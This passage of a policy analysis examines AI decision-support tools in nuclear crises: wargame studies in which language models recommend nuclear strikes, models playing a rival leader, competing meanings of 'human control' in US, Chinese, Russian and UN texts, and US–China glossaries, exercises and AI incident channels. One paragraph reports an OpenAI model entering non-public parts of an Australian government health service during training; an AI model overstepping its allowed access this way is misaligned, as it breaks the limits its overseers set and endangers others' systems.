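| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |
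| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 87% | 100% | 97% |

The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet recommended a strike 93 per cent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 per cent of the time when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons reflects the memory of their victims, and the model did use more moral language in Japanese. But no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and this explanation does not account for why Gemini recommended strikes more often in French.

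The study did not test Chinese or Russian, so it cannot show whether American and Chinese staffs would get different advice if they asked a model the same question in their own languages. The launch rates also do not predict real advice, because the rules guaranteed that a launch would win at no risk. GPT-5.2's behaviour depended so heavily on the set-up that an official who had seen only one experiment would badly misjudge the model. It recommended a strike in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs, almost never recommended nuclear use in the 2026 benchmark, and avoided escalation in Payne's games until a deadline approached.

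### When the model plays the enemy

The models in Payne's games acted as leaders, not as decision-support tools. They had to win a contest, and their orders took effect at once. A tool gives a summary or a list of options to people who can question it and who may never ask what it would do in their place. This is a good reason not to read the 95 per cent figure as a prediction about real crises. It matters less for the nuclear benchmark, which asked models for a recommendation to a state, although the benchmark limited them to five options and real advisers can suggest others.

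Another reason for caution is that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba have all released newer generations of models than the ones in these crisis tests, and the newer models may behave differently. The older results still matter for any armed force that keeps using an approved model after its maker has released a newer one.

Planners may, however, want a simulated leader, because wargames need someone to play the enemy and a model can do so thousands of times at little cost. Payne recommends using models to simulate crises, provided researchers first establish where the models' reasoning differs from humans'. There is little public evidence that armed forces already use models to play a rival. Claude was reportedly used in the Iran war, including for battle simulations, but it is not publicly known whether it played Iranian leaders.

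The main danger is that the simulated enemy may reflect the assumptions of the planner's own side. An American planner who asks an American model, in English, to play China's leader will get answers that draw heavily on English-language writing about China, much of it by American analysts. Any intelligence reports the planner adds to the prompt also come from American agencies. If the simulated leader then behaves as those analysts expect, the planner may mistake a repetition of their views for confirmation. The Soviet RYAN model had a similar flaw, because its designers' assumptions about American behaviour determined what its scores seemed to mean.

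Payne's experiment contains a small example. The side modelled on the United States received an intelligence file that called the rival leader erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and "dangerously high" in risk tolerance. On the third turn of one game, GPT-5.2 reported that the rival's profile suggested "erratic, dramatic gestures and dangerously high risk tolerance". This assessment repeated the file almost word for word, although Payne writes that the models' views of one another "emerged organically", and some clearly did come from watching the rival's moves. A commander who had not seen the file could mistake the assessment for a fresh judgement.

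A simulated rival can also be wrong in ways that nobody wrote into the file. None of Payne's models ever made a concession, so planners who had rehearsed the 1962 Cuban missile crisis against them would not have seen the rival withdraw its missiles, as Nikita Khrushchev did to end the crisis.

Fine-tuning, or further training on selected material, could make the problem worse. Jensen and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the US Air Force test models against its own doctrine and tune them to fit. That is sensible for a tool that drafts American plans, but the same tool would play a Chinese commander badly because it would tend to give him American assumptions, an error known as mirror-imaging. A planner could instead have the model reason in Chinese or add Chinese military writing, but much of that writing is official and shows what the authorities allow people to publish.

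Telling the model to take China's side does not solve the problem either. The models told to answer as a Chinese patriot backed China's version of events almost every time, but Chinese specialists disagree in print about false alarms and the use of AI in nuclear command. An American staff that practised against such a model would be preparing for a more united opponent than the one it might face.

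## What states mean by human control

Governments usually respond to worries about these tools by promising that humans will stay in control. The United States, China, Britain, France and India have all made this promise in some form about nuclear weapons, and Russia accepts the principle for military AI in general. The promise rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. It is much less clear how the promise limits software that filters warnings, condenses reports and ranks options in the minutes or hours before a launch order.

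### Four readings of one phrase

On the narrowest reading, human control means that a person gives the final order. For example, someone with the authority to launch a missile must decide to do so before it is launched, but how they reach that decision does not matter.

Human control can also mean that a person can stop the system. An autonomous weapon then needs a working off switch, while a decision-support tool needs someone who can reject its output before anyone acts on it, since nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight.

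A more demanding reading is that a person must understand the basis of the advice. A leader might know only that software wrote part of the briefing, or might also know what data it used and why it recommended one option over another. Retired general John Shanahan has proposed that nuclear briefings disclose any use of generative AI, which would ensure only the first of these.

Finally, human control can mean that people control every step that shapes the choice. Taken literally, this would rule out every modern warning system, because computers have processed radar and satellite signals since the Cold War. A workable version would require that, at each step, someone has checked the software's work or has the time and information to do so.

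"Human in the loop" means something different from "human control", although officials often use the phrases interchangeably. It is an engineering term for a system that cannot complete its task until a person acts. If the system runs by itself while a person watches and can interrupt, the person is "on the loop". Both terms describe a person's place in a process, whereas human control concerns whether a person's judgement affects the result. A launch officer who turns a key on an authenticated order is in the loop but does not get to judge whether the order is wise. Planners who restrict a weapon to one type of target, in one area, for one hour have some control over it, although none of them is in the loop when it fires.

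American policy uses several expressions for human control. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for critical nuclear actions. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which people can exercise before they activate the weapon. Many other governments prefer "meaningful human control". Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that the Chinese side in unofficial talks with American experts has begun to define that phrase more concretely, while the Americans do not use it.

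### Three cases

A planning tool might show a leader a single option, which the leader approves. A warning officer might receive an alert that software has already filtered and pass it on because there is no time to check it. A leader might make a decision after reading an intelligence briefing that staff produced with an AI summary. In all three cases a human decides whether to use force, so none is automatic in the sense that worries the public.

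| Reading of human control | Leader approves the only option shown | Officer passes on an unchecked warning | Leader relies on an AI summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person gives the final order | yes | yes, if a leader still decides | yes |
| A person can stop the system | yes, but only by refusing to act | in name only for the officer; yes for the leader | yes |
| A person understands the basis of the advice | only if someone can explain what the tool rejected | no | only if the leader knows of the summary and staff know what it left out |
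| People control every step | no | no | only if staff check it against the original reports |

A leader who is shown only one option by a decision-support tool can reject it, so he has real control over whether to act but hardly any over how. If the tool discarded a milder option because it scored slightly lower on speed, the leader's approval of the remaining option does not show that he would have rejected the milder one. He could ask for alternatives if there were time, but a tool that produces options in seconds can create an expectation that he will decide just as quickly.

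The officer's case is the most troubling, because a human presence that adds nothing can still make a warning more persuasive. An officer who has no time to check passes on every alert, real or false, so the officer's agreement carries no information. The invented warning tool from earlier multiplies the odds of an attack by 95, so for a calm state that started at 1 in 1,000, an alert means a probability of about 9 per cent. If the leader wrongly believes that officers catch nine false alarms in ten and pass on every real one, the leader will multiply the odds by 950 and put the chance of an attack at about 49 per cent, when it is still about 9 per cent.

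The AI summary is harder to judge because human control depends almost entirely on the staff. An analyst who has read the 40 original reports can see that the software dropped the one report that contradicted the rest. If nobody has read them, neither the leader nor the staff knows about the omission. Leaders relied on summaries long before AI, and human aides also leave things out. But a leader can ask an aide why a report is missing, and learns over the years which aides exaggerate.

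All three cases count as human control under the final-order reading. A government could therefore run its nuclear planning in any of these ways and truthfully say that humans control its nuclear weapons.

### From "informing" to "the decision"

The American, British and French pledge of 2022 applies to more than the final order to use nuclear weapons. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the United Nations for all three governments, repeats the promise of "human control and involvement" for every action "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Warnings and lists of options inform these decisions, so on a natural reading the pledge covers decision-support tools. An officer who relays a warning without checking it is certainly involved in the decision, but it would be a stretch to call that control.

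The pledge also contains a loophole, because each government judges for itself which actions are "critical". A satellite report of incoming missiles is surely critical. An AI summary of foreign news reports may also be, depending on how a leader later uses it, but nobody can know that when the software generates the summary.

These declarations helped make an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command unattractive to Beijing as a bargaining point. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use* (2024) argued that a joint pledge would look like China accepting American terms, since Washington had already committed itself in public and members of Congress from both parties had introduced bills against AI-initiated launches.

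China's conduct later that year partly supported this. In September 2024 it declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action from a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, which the United States supported. The summit was part of the REAIM series, which the Netherlands and South Korea had started outside the United Nations. Yet on 16 November Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...". China evidently could accept a pledge on human control when it was one short sentence agreed between two equals.

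The sentence is also narrower than the Western pledge because it covers "the decision" but not the actions that inform it. All three test cases satisfy the sentence. An engineer at a Chinese early-warning academy who merges satellite and radar readings into one verdict could carry on as before, and so could an American contractor.

### The United Nations vote

In 2025 Mexico tried to extend the principle to the whole of nuclear command. Its draft became UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demands that "human control and oversight" continue over NC3 systems, whether or not they use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that implement this and affirm that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution is not legally binding.

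The preamble comes much closer to addressing decision support than the Biden–Xi sentence does. It expresses concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments and shortened action and response windows", and about hallucinations and misleading outputs. In principle, the resolution's demand covers an alert on a warning screen as well as a launch order. But because the resolution defines neither control nor oversight, a government could claim to comply by putting a supervisor in the room.

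The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, list the opponents as Argentina, Britain, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The full Assembly adopted the draft on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

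| State | Vote on 1 December 2025 | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France, United States | against | the text understates AI's possible benefits |
| Russia | against | the initiative is premature, and "human control" has no agreed meaning |
| Israel, North Korea | against | none recorded |
| India | abstained | key concepts lack a common understanding, and AI could improve NC3 |
| Pakistan | abstained | the text omits risks outside NC3 and differences in national practice |
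| China | abstained | similar to the other nuclear states' reasons, according to RSIS |

The three Western governments opposed the resolution and repeated their own pledge in the same statement. Both positions are defensible because the pledge covers "critical" actions, while the resolution covers entire systems, which could include software that schedules repairs to a missile. But the governments did not give this reason, and their vote does not prove that they reject human control over warnings or options.

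The resolution's preamble attributes the pledge on "informing and executing" only to France and Britain. It mentions the United States only alongside China, for the narrower sentence about the decision. The Trump administration had reaffirmed the broader pledge a month earlier through the French statement, but a reader in Beijing who saw only the resolution might conclude that Washington had dropped it.

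The United States objected partly to the forum. It also voted against a more general resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to UN meeting coverage. Bjertén and Varella quote the American delegation's complaint that this text could lead to "a global governance regime" for a critical technology. Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan were not among the ten states that opposed it or abstained, so their reluctance on the other resolution was about nuclear command or that particular text, not about discussing military AI at the UN.

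India described a middle position most clearly. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but objected that states had no shared understanding of the concepts involved. So India accepted the final-order reading and declined to commit to anything wider.

Some supporters also had doubts. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text left out what is specific about human control over nuclear weapons. It abstained on the paragraph about AI's technical faults, partly because the wording might imply that a software error could directly cause a nuclear incident. That paragraph passed the Assembly by 104 to 7 with 47 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. Iran wanted "meaningful human control" over nuclear decisions, and Zimbabwe wanted total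 human control. Egypt regretted that Mexico had weakened the draft to win support from nuclear states that still rejected it.

Commentary tends to reduce the resolution to the narrower promise. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) summarises it as a call to ensure that humans "exercise ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons". "Ultimate control" suggests control over the final order to use the weapons, and the summary omits the Assembly's request for oversight of the systems that produce the warning.

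### American and Chinese accounts in 2026

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in early 2026. Thirty-five of the 85 participating countries signed its declaration, but the United States and China did not, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China's foreign ministry nevertheless reported that its delegate had called for "relevant weapon systems" to always remain under human control. This wording may exclude decision support altogether, because a warning program or a language model that drafts briefings is not obviously a weapon system.

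Geopolitechs also relays an explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for the official newspaper *Beijing Daily*, who attributes China's refusal to the vagueness of terms such as "responsible use" and to a fear that the rules would preserve Western technological advantages. Jin says the United States refused because it wanted to avoid constraints and keep its intentions ambiguous. A Chinese journalist is a weak source for American motives, although the American votes at the UN in 2025 are consistent with a wish to avoid constraints. The complaint about vagueness is fair, but it applies equally to "human control", a term China uses without defining.

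In September 2026 Xi visited President Trump at the White House. Lonergan quotes the Chinese government's account of the meeting, which affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The passage Lonergan quotes from the American fact sheet covers other outcomes, a dialogue on "super intelligence" (the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI) and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese sentence is broad enough to cover civilian chatbots as well as missile warning, and it does not mention nuclear weapons.

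The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, covers Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's description of the agreement in a CNBC interview on 20 November. His wording varied during the interview. He first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

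These descriptions differ considerably. "Any military decisions" would include the choice of a single target, while limiting the rule to "major" operations would leave smaller strikes to software. The first version also assumes that the machine makes the decision and the human is only involved in it. "Involved" is weaker than "control", since the officer who relays an unchecked warning would count as involved. Bessent was speaking to a television interviewer, so his exact words may not be a reliable guide, but no more precise wording is available.

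Reuters quotes no Chinese official on the agreement, and China does not appear to have publicly confirmed Bessent's account. The account is plausible, given what Beijing said in September and at A Coruña. But if Xi made only a general statement that humans should control AI, an American official could easily have described it as an agreement about military operations.

The texts differ more in what they put under human control than in the term itself. The usual Chinese expression, *renlei kongzhi*, literally means "human control", so translation is probably not the main source of difficulty.

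| Text | What humans are to control or take part in | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Western pledge, 2022 | all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | United States, Britain, France |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | the decision to use nuclear weapons | United States and China |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | nuclear command, control and communications systems | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons |
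| Chinese account of A Coruña, 2026 | relevant weapon systems | China |
| Chinese account of the White House meeting, September 2026 | AI | China |
| Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | "any military decisions" or "major" operations | United States |

None of the Chinese formulas mentions the information that goes into a decision, so an American official cannot cite a Chinese promise on the subject. This omission does not prove that Chinese leaders would let software filter their warnings without supervision.

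### Russia's definition

Russia has said more than the other nuclear powers about what it thinks human control includes. During the 2025 debate, its delegate gave the lack of a shared meaning as a reason to vote against the nuclear resolution. According to a United Nations transcript, the delegate argued that without agreed basic terms, any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations. Russia also wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability.

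In June 2026 the Russian Federation (2026) set out its position on military AI in general. It accepts that human control reduces risk, but holds that each state decides what form that control takes and that it need not be direct. The methods it lists include making a system more reliable, limiting its targets, area and hours of operation, testing it in realistic conditions and allowing only trained operators to use it. They also include timely intervention and deactivation, and supervising how components are made and disposed of.

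This is a coherent idea of control through design, and engineers elsewhere would recognise much of it. A well-tested system with narrow limits may be safer than a badly tested one supervised by a tired officer. For nuclear decisions, though, the definition is so permissive that a state could claim human control over a system no person touches during a crisis, because people built it, tested it and set its limits years earlier. Even a fully automatic version of Perimeter, the Soviet-built retaliation system, might qualify. Russia has not made that claim, and the position paper does not discuss nuclear command.

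The paper openly opposes the view that human control requires understanding the system. It calls "reliability, explainability and traceability" subjective concepts that would only complicate international talks. Explainability means that a person can find out why a system produced its output, and traceability means that a person can follow the output back to its data. Without either, a leader can hardly know the basis of a machine's advice. The objection to reliability is inconsistent with Russia's own list of control methods, which begins with reliability.

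Russia also calls the REAIM summits destructive, arguing that a small group writes standards there and then imposes them on everyone else. It asks who would judge whether a state's use of AI is "responsible", and by what criteria. That is a good question, but letting each state define human control for itself also leaves it unanswered, because a rival has no way to tell a serious national standard from an empty one.

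### Is the vagueness useful?

The first argument for vague wording is that it lets states keep their secrets. No nuclear power will show a rival how its warning software works, so none would sign a pledge that depended on such details. A short statement about the decision to use nuclear weapons doesn't require either side to reveal anything. It still sets an important limit, because a government that built a fully automatic launch system would be breaking its word in public. The Western pledge of 2022 has also remained in place after a change of American president, which suggests that officials with quite different views of AI can accept it.

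Supporters of the UN resolution make a similar argument about time. RSIS regards the resolution as a platform on which states can gradually work out norms. It acknowledges that they have yet to settle how to define human control, what counts as oversight, or how anyone can be held accountable in such a secret field. States have often agreed on a principle first and argued about its application for years afterwards. If they wait for complete definitions, as Russia proposes, every military could have installed the tools by then.

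However, states can all accept the same phrase without discovering until a crisis that they disagree about what it means. In the earlier example of two rivals, state A goes on alert and state B estimates the chance that A is planning an attack. B puts it at about 70 per cent if it thinks A's tools seldom cause needless alerts, and at about 19 per cent if it thinks they often do.

Now suppose A has pledged human control, meaning only that its leader gives the final order. B takes the pledge to mean that A's officers check every warning before acting on it. B therefore assumes that needless alerts are rare and that this one is deliberate, and raises its estimate of an attack from 19 per cent to 70. Both governments made the pledge to reassure each other, but without it B might have kept a more realistic opinion of A's software.

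This danger arises only if B reads too much into the words, which experienced officials may not do. American and Chinese negotiators presumably know that "the decision to use nuclear weapons" is a narrow phrase, and may have chosen it for that reason. The risk is greater with officers and politicians who did not take part in the negotiations and know the pledge only as "human control". The loose summaries of the UN resolution and the Treasury Secretary's changing wording show how quickly people drop the qualifications.

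The vagueness has therefore been useful for the final order, where the governments probably mean much the same thing. It is a poor basis for assumptions about warnings, summaries and ranked options, where the Western pledge is broader than anything China has said and Russia rejects one of the main tests. Governments could reduce the confusion without exposing their sensors or software. They could say, for example, whether an officer may pass on a warning that nobody has checked, whether a leader always receives more than one option, and whether staff must disclose that AI helped to write a briefing. Russia's paper leaves some room for such talks, since it lists AI systems that "directly support combat operations" among the subjects Russia is willing to discuss.

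## Glossaries, exercises and incident channels

Two governments that promise human control can use glossaries, exercises and incident channels to find out what each means by it. A glossary compares how the two sides define their terms. An exercise takes each side's people through an imaginary crisis and gives some idea of how they would act on a tool's output. An incident channel lets one side tell the other that a real system has failed, while there may still be time to prevent a bad response. Officials meet in Track 1 talks, private experts in Track 2, and both in Track 1.5.

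### The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary

The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have held a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. By June 2026 the two teams had met 14 times and published three reports on terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The ninth meeting was in February 2024, so the teams have met about every six months throughout, despite a pandemic and two changes of American president.

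Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes the talks, which two private foundations pay for and the teams hold quietly in neutral countries. The teams found early on that they needed a glossary to know exactly what the other side meant. At the Munich meeting in February 2024, they took up the first six entries: three kinds of system (weapons, unmanned and autonomous weapons systems), lethality, autonomy and automation, and human-machine interaction. They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published and did not try to write shared ones.

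Official definitions of autonomous weapons show why this is useful. The American definitions in the table come from the Pentagon's directive on such weapons and a 2016 study by its Defense Science Board. The Chinese ones come from a position paper China submitted in 2018 to United Nations weapons talks.

| Term | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | the machine can work out and choose between courses of action to reach a goal | no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task |
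| Autonomous weapon | once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator | it is lethal and autonomous, nobody can stop it, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn in ways that exceed human expectations |
| Lethality | not required, since the directive also covers non-lethal force | required, in the form of a sufficient payload |

A drone that finds and attacks its own targets but has a working abort button is an autonomous weapon under the American definition but not under the Chinese one, which excludes weapons that a person can stop. A Chinese diplomat could truthfully say that China has no autonomous weapons even if its army had deployed thousands of these drones, and an American who knew only the Pentagon's definition would conclude that the diplomat was lying. In 2022 China applied the same list of features to the weapons it considers unacceptable,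 so the ban it supports on "unacceptable" systems would not cover this drone.

The two-column method is a good one because a merged definition would have hidden this difference. But published definitions show only what a government is willing to print, and an officer at a warning centre may use the same words to mean something else.

The choice of terms matters as much as the method. Five of the first six terms concern weapons or machines in general, and only "human-machine interaction" comes close to decision support. An entry for "high confidence", "confirmed" or "launch under attack" would do more to prevent a misreading in a nuclear crisis, but comparing official definitions works only for terms that both governments have defined in public. Many of the words officers use to pass on a warning would lack a public definition from at least one government. Finding those gaps would still be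 useful, because each side would learn that it had been guessing what the other meant.

The teams also reached some substantive conclusions. By early 2024 they had agreed that humans must control and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Their presidents endorsed a similar statement several months later.

### The five-power nuclear glossary

In 2015, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty published a glossary of more than 200 nuclear terms, each with one definition that all five accepted. China led the work. The five states presented an updated edition around the time of the treaty's 2022 review conference.

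Agreeing on a single text lets each government hold the others to it. Each can also veto wording, so the method favours terms whose meaning is already settled. Much of the glossary covers treaties, safeguards and verification, where the five governments could reuse language they had already accepted. A common entry for a term such as "launch on warning" would be far harder to write, because China might have to reveal how it plans to use its new silos and the United States might have to stop calling its own version "launch under attack".

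The five-power glossary is therefore useful for drafting treaties, while the Brookings–Tsinghua comparison is better for finding misunderstandings. The five governments could combine the two approaches fairly easily by keeping their common definitions and adding a section of disputed terms, with a column for each government. Russia, which has objected that "human control" has no agreed meaning, could then state its own meaning without having to accept anyone else's.

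### What an exercise can disclose

In a scenario exercise, players receive an imaginary situation in stages and decide what to do at each one. In a joint exercise, teams from both countries meet and respond to each other's moves. In a parallel exercise, each team plays the same script at home, and the teams exchange written answers afterwards. Joint play shows how each side interprets the other's actions, but the players know that a rival is watching. Parallel play may produce franker discussion, though each government can edit its team's answers before sending them.

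Unlike a glossary, an exercise can show where a disagreement comes from. Suppose a fictional warning tool reports that a rival is preparing to strike, and each team writes down how likely it thinks an attack is before and after the report. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the report divided by the odds before it give the likelihood ratio the team implicitly assigned to the report.

| Team | Estimate before the report | Estimate after it | Implied likelihood ratio |
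|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5% | 40% | about 13 |
| Blue | 5% | 15% | about 3 |
| Green | 20% | 76% | about 13 |

Red and Blue agree about the rival but disagree about the tool, so they could usefully spend the afternoon on how engineers test such software. Red and Green agree about the tool, but Green already thought an attack four times as likely as Red did, so test results would not narrow their difference. Without the first column, an observer would see three different numbers but not why they differ.

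The organisers can find the action threshold in a similar way. They tell the teams that the probability is 20 per cent, then 40, 60 and 80, and ask each time whether they would send bombers to other airfields. A team that waits at 40 and acts at 60 has a threshold between the two. The exercise doesn't require anyone to describe a real sensor or war plan.

Xiao and colleagues include an essay by Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua specialist, whose proposal would suit such a script. Sun wants the two countries to break nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios down into deployment and decision-making steps, and to look for the risks in each. Players could say at which of those steps they would allow software to filter, summarise or recommend. Their answers would reveal more about what they mean by human control than another declaration would.

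The weakness of these exercises is that players may not know the answers or may not give them honestly. Sun envisages Track 2 talks among think tanks, scholars and retired officers. A general who retired ten years ago can describe how headquarters staff think but probably not which software they use now. Serving officers know more but are less free to discuss it. A team might also claim a higher threshold than its government has to look responsible, or a lower one to frighten the other side. Organisers can reduce this temptation by using fictional countries, as the Institute for Security and Technology did in its American exercise on AI advice, but players then have no reason to reveal how likely they think a real rival is to attack.

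Brookings' account of its dialogue describes discussions and definitions but no scenario exercise. There is very little public evidence that American and Chinese teams have worked through a crisis involving decision-support tools, even though an exercise could test what matters most for nuclear warning.

### From Geneva to the "Super Intelligence Dialogue"

Official talks on AI between the United States and China have moved slowly. The first took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Sun, officials discussed the technology's risks, its global governance and other matters of concern to either side. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office. After a meeting in Busan in 2025, Presidents Trump and Xi said they would continue to cooperate on AI. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue,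 which Xiao and colleagues call a resumption.

The practical work began in New York on September 20 that year, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out export controls on computer chips and that Beijing did not say at once whether it accepted the proposal. Keeping chips out was sensible, since a quarrel over them could easily have ended the discussion. The two subjects stayed separate in November, when Washington tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen summit and the two presidents still discussed AI there.

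A few days after the New York meeting, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, and that follow-up work would go through the same consultations (华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). The official AI dialogue therefore grew out of trade talks, and was led by a finance minister and the vice-premier for the economy. The ministry named no military officials.

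Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement when Xi visited Washington later that week. Each government then published its own version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | the two countries "established" it | they "agree on the establishment" of it |
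| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese text, which Xinhua published as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), never uses the term. The governments had set up a forum to reduce misunderstandings, but within a day or so they had published conflicting accounts of its name.

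This may be harmless, because Trump uses "super intelligence" simply as a new word for AI. But many researchers use it to mean a machine that surpasses humans at almost everything. A program that distinguishes missiles from sunlit clouds is AI but is nowhere near superintelligent in that sense, so an official deciding whether its failure was an "SI incident" might reasonably think the channel was for something else.

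### Did the November exchange take place?

A week before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the dialogue there would involve sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for a separate session, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent afterwards described an understanding about humans in military decisions but did not describe a session of the dialogue, at least in the interview AsiaOne reported.

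Five days later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (财新网, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Caixin, still described the exchange as due in November. It links to a Caixin headline of 19 November in which Xi calls on both countries to keep AI under human control. The headline gives China's side of the presidents' conversation in general terms, without Bessent's reference to military operations. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how their understanding would work.

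The presidents talked about AI in November, and either government could count this as the promised exchange. There is no good public evidence that a separate working session took place. Neither government appears to have published a list of participants, so it is not known whether anyone from the armed forces took part. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be a natural occasion to announce a delayed session.

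Military participation matters because the military, not the Treasury, operates warning satellites. In 2024 Brookings wanted the governments to discuss military uses of AI directly, including how to avoid unintended escalation. Sun more cautiously advises the two countries to build on principles they already share rather than rush into substantive military talks. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, also favours exploring confidence-building measures for military AI. So far, the official dialogue looks closer to Sun's advice.

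### What counts as an incident?

American officials have come closest to defining which incidents the channel would cover. ABC News reported in *Bessent* (2026) that the proposed system was for AI incidents that "could threaten national security". Bessent later spoke of serious incidents involving a government's own "SI models". Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what would be serious enough for the channel or what a notification would contain. EconoTimes adds that nobody has said who would staff it or what should happen after an alert.

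During internal training in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into parts of an Australian government health-statistics service that were not open to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Because the incident involved an American model and an Australian system, Washington could reasonably see no need to tell Beijing. But Beijing would probably like to know, since an American model that can enter one government's computers by accident might also enter China's.

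In another scenario, criminals use a Chinese model to attack an American power grid. Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were already being used in cyberattacks. The Chinese authorities might not know about the attack until Washington told them, and the message would sound like an accusation.

The case most directly relevant to nuclear risk is a failure in a warning tool. Suppose an American program labels a Chinese satellite launch as a missile attack, and a commander puts bombers on alert before anyone finds the mistake. This would certainly threaten national security. Yet the program may be too small and specialised for anyone to call it an "SI model", and the Pentagon would be very reluctant to admit that its warning system had failed. The existing descriptions do not exclude such a case, but they do not require the Pentagon to report it.

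Xiao fears that governments will increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent. Christopher LaRoche made a related point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes. In his view, the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and no common understanding of how to respond. One of them could then mistake a technical fault for an attack even with a working telephone line.

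A message also has to be believable. In the earlier example, state B sees state A go on alert and puts the chance of a planned attack at 70 per cent. A then sends word that its software made a mistake. If a peaceful A would send this message 90 per cent of the time, and an A planning an attack would send it half the time as a trick, B's estimate falls only to about 57 per cent. The agreed procedure could also require A to take its bombers off alert within the hour, where B's satellites can see them. An attacker would be much less willing to do that. If it would do so only 5 per cent of the time, and a peaceful A would still do so 90 per cent of the time, B's estimate falls to about 12 per cent.

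The second procedure works better because it pairs the message with a step that an attacker would not want to take. Washington and Beijing could agree on such steps in advance without revealing why any program had failed. Military officers would need to be involved, since Treasury officials have no authority to order bombers to stand down.

### Military talks without AI

American and Chinese officers have their own channels, including the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon director for China policy, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's office for international cooperation led the talks, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). They discussed additional channels for managing a crisis and ways to communicate quickly. In a bilingual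 statement published by 新华网, *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026), China's defence ministry called the meeting the group's fourth and said it had dealt with avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation.

Neither government's summary mentions AI. The public summaries are short and the officers may have discussed it anyway, but as far as outsiders can tell, economic officials discuss AI incidents while officers separately discuss military crises. A false alarm from a decision-support tool would concern both groups, and each could assume the other was dealing with it.

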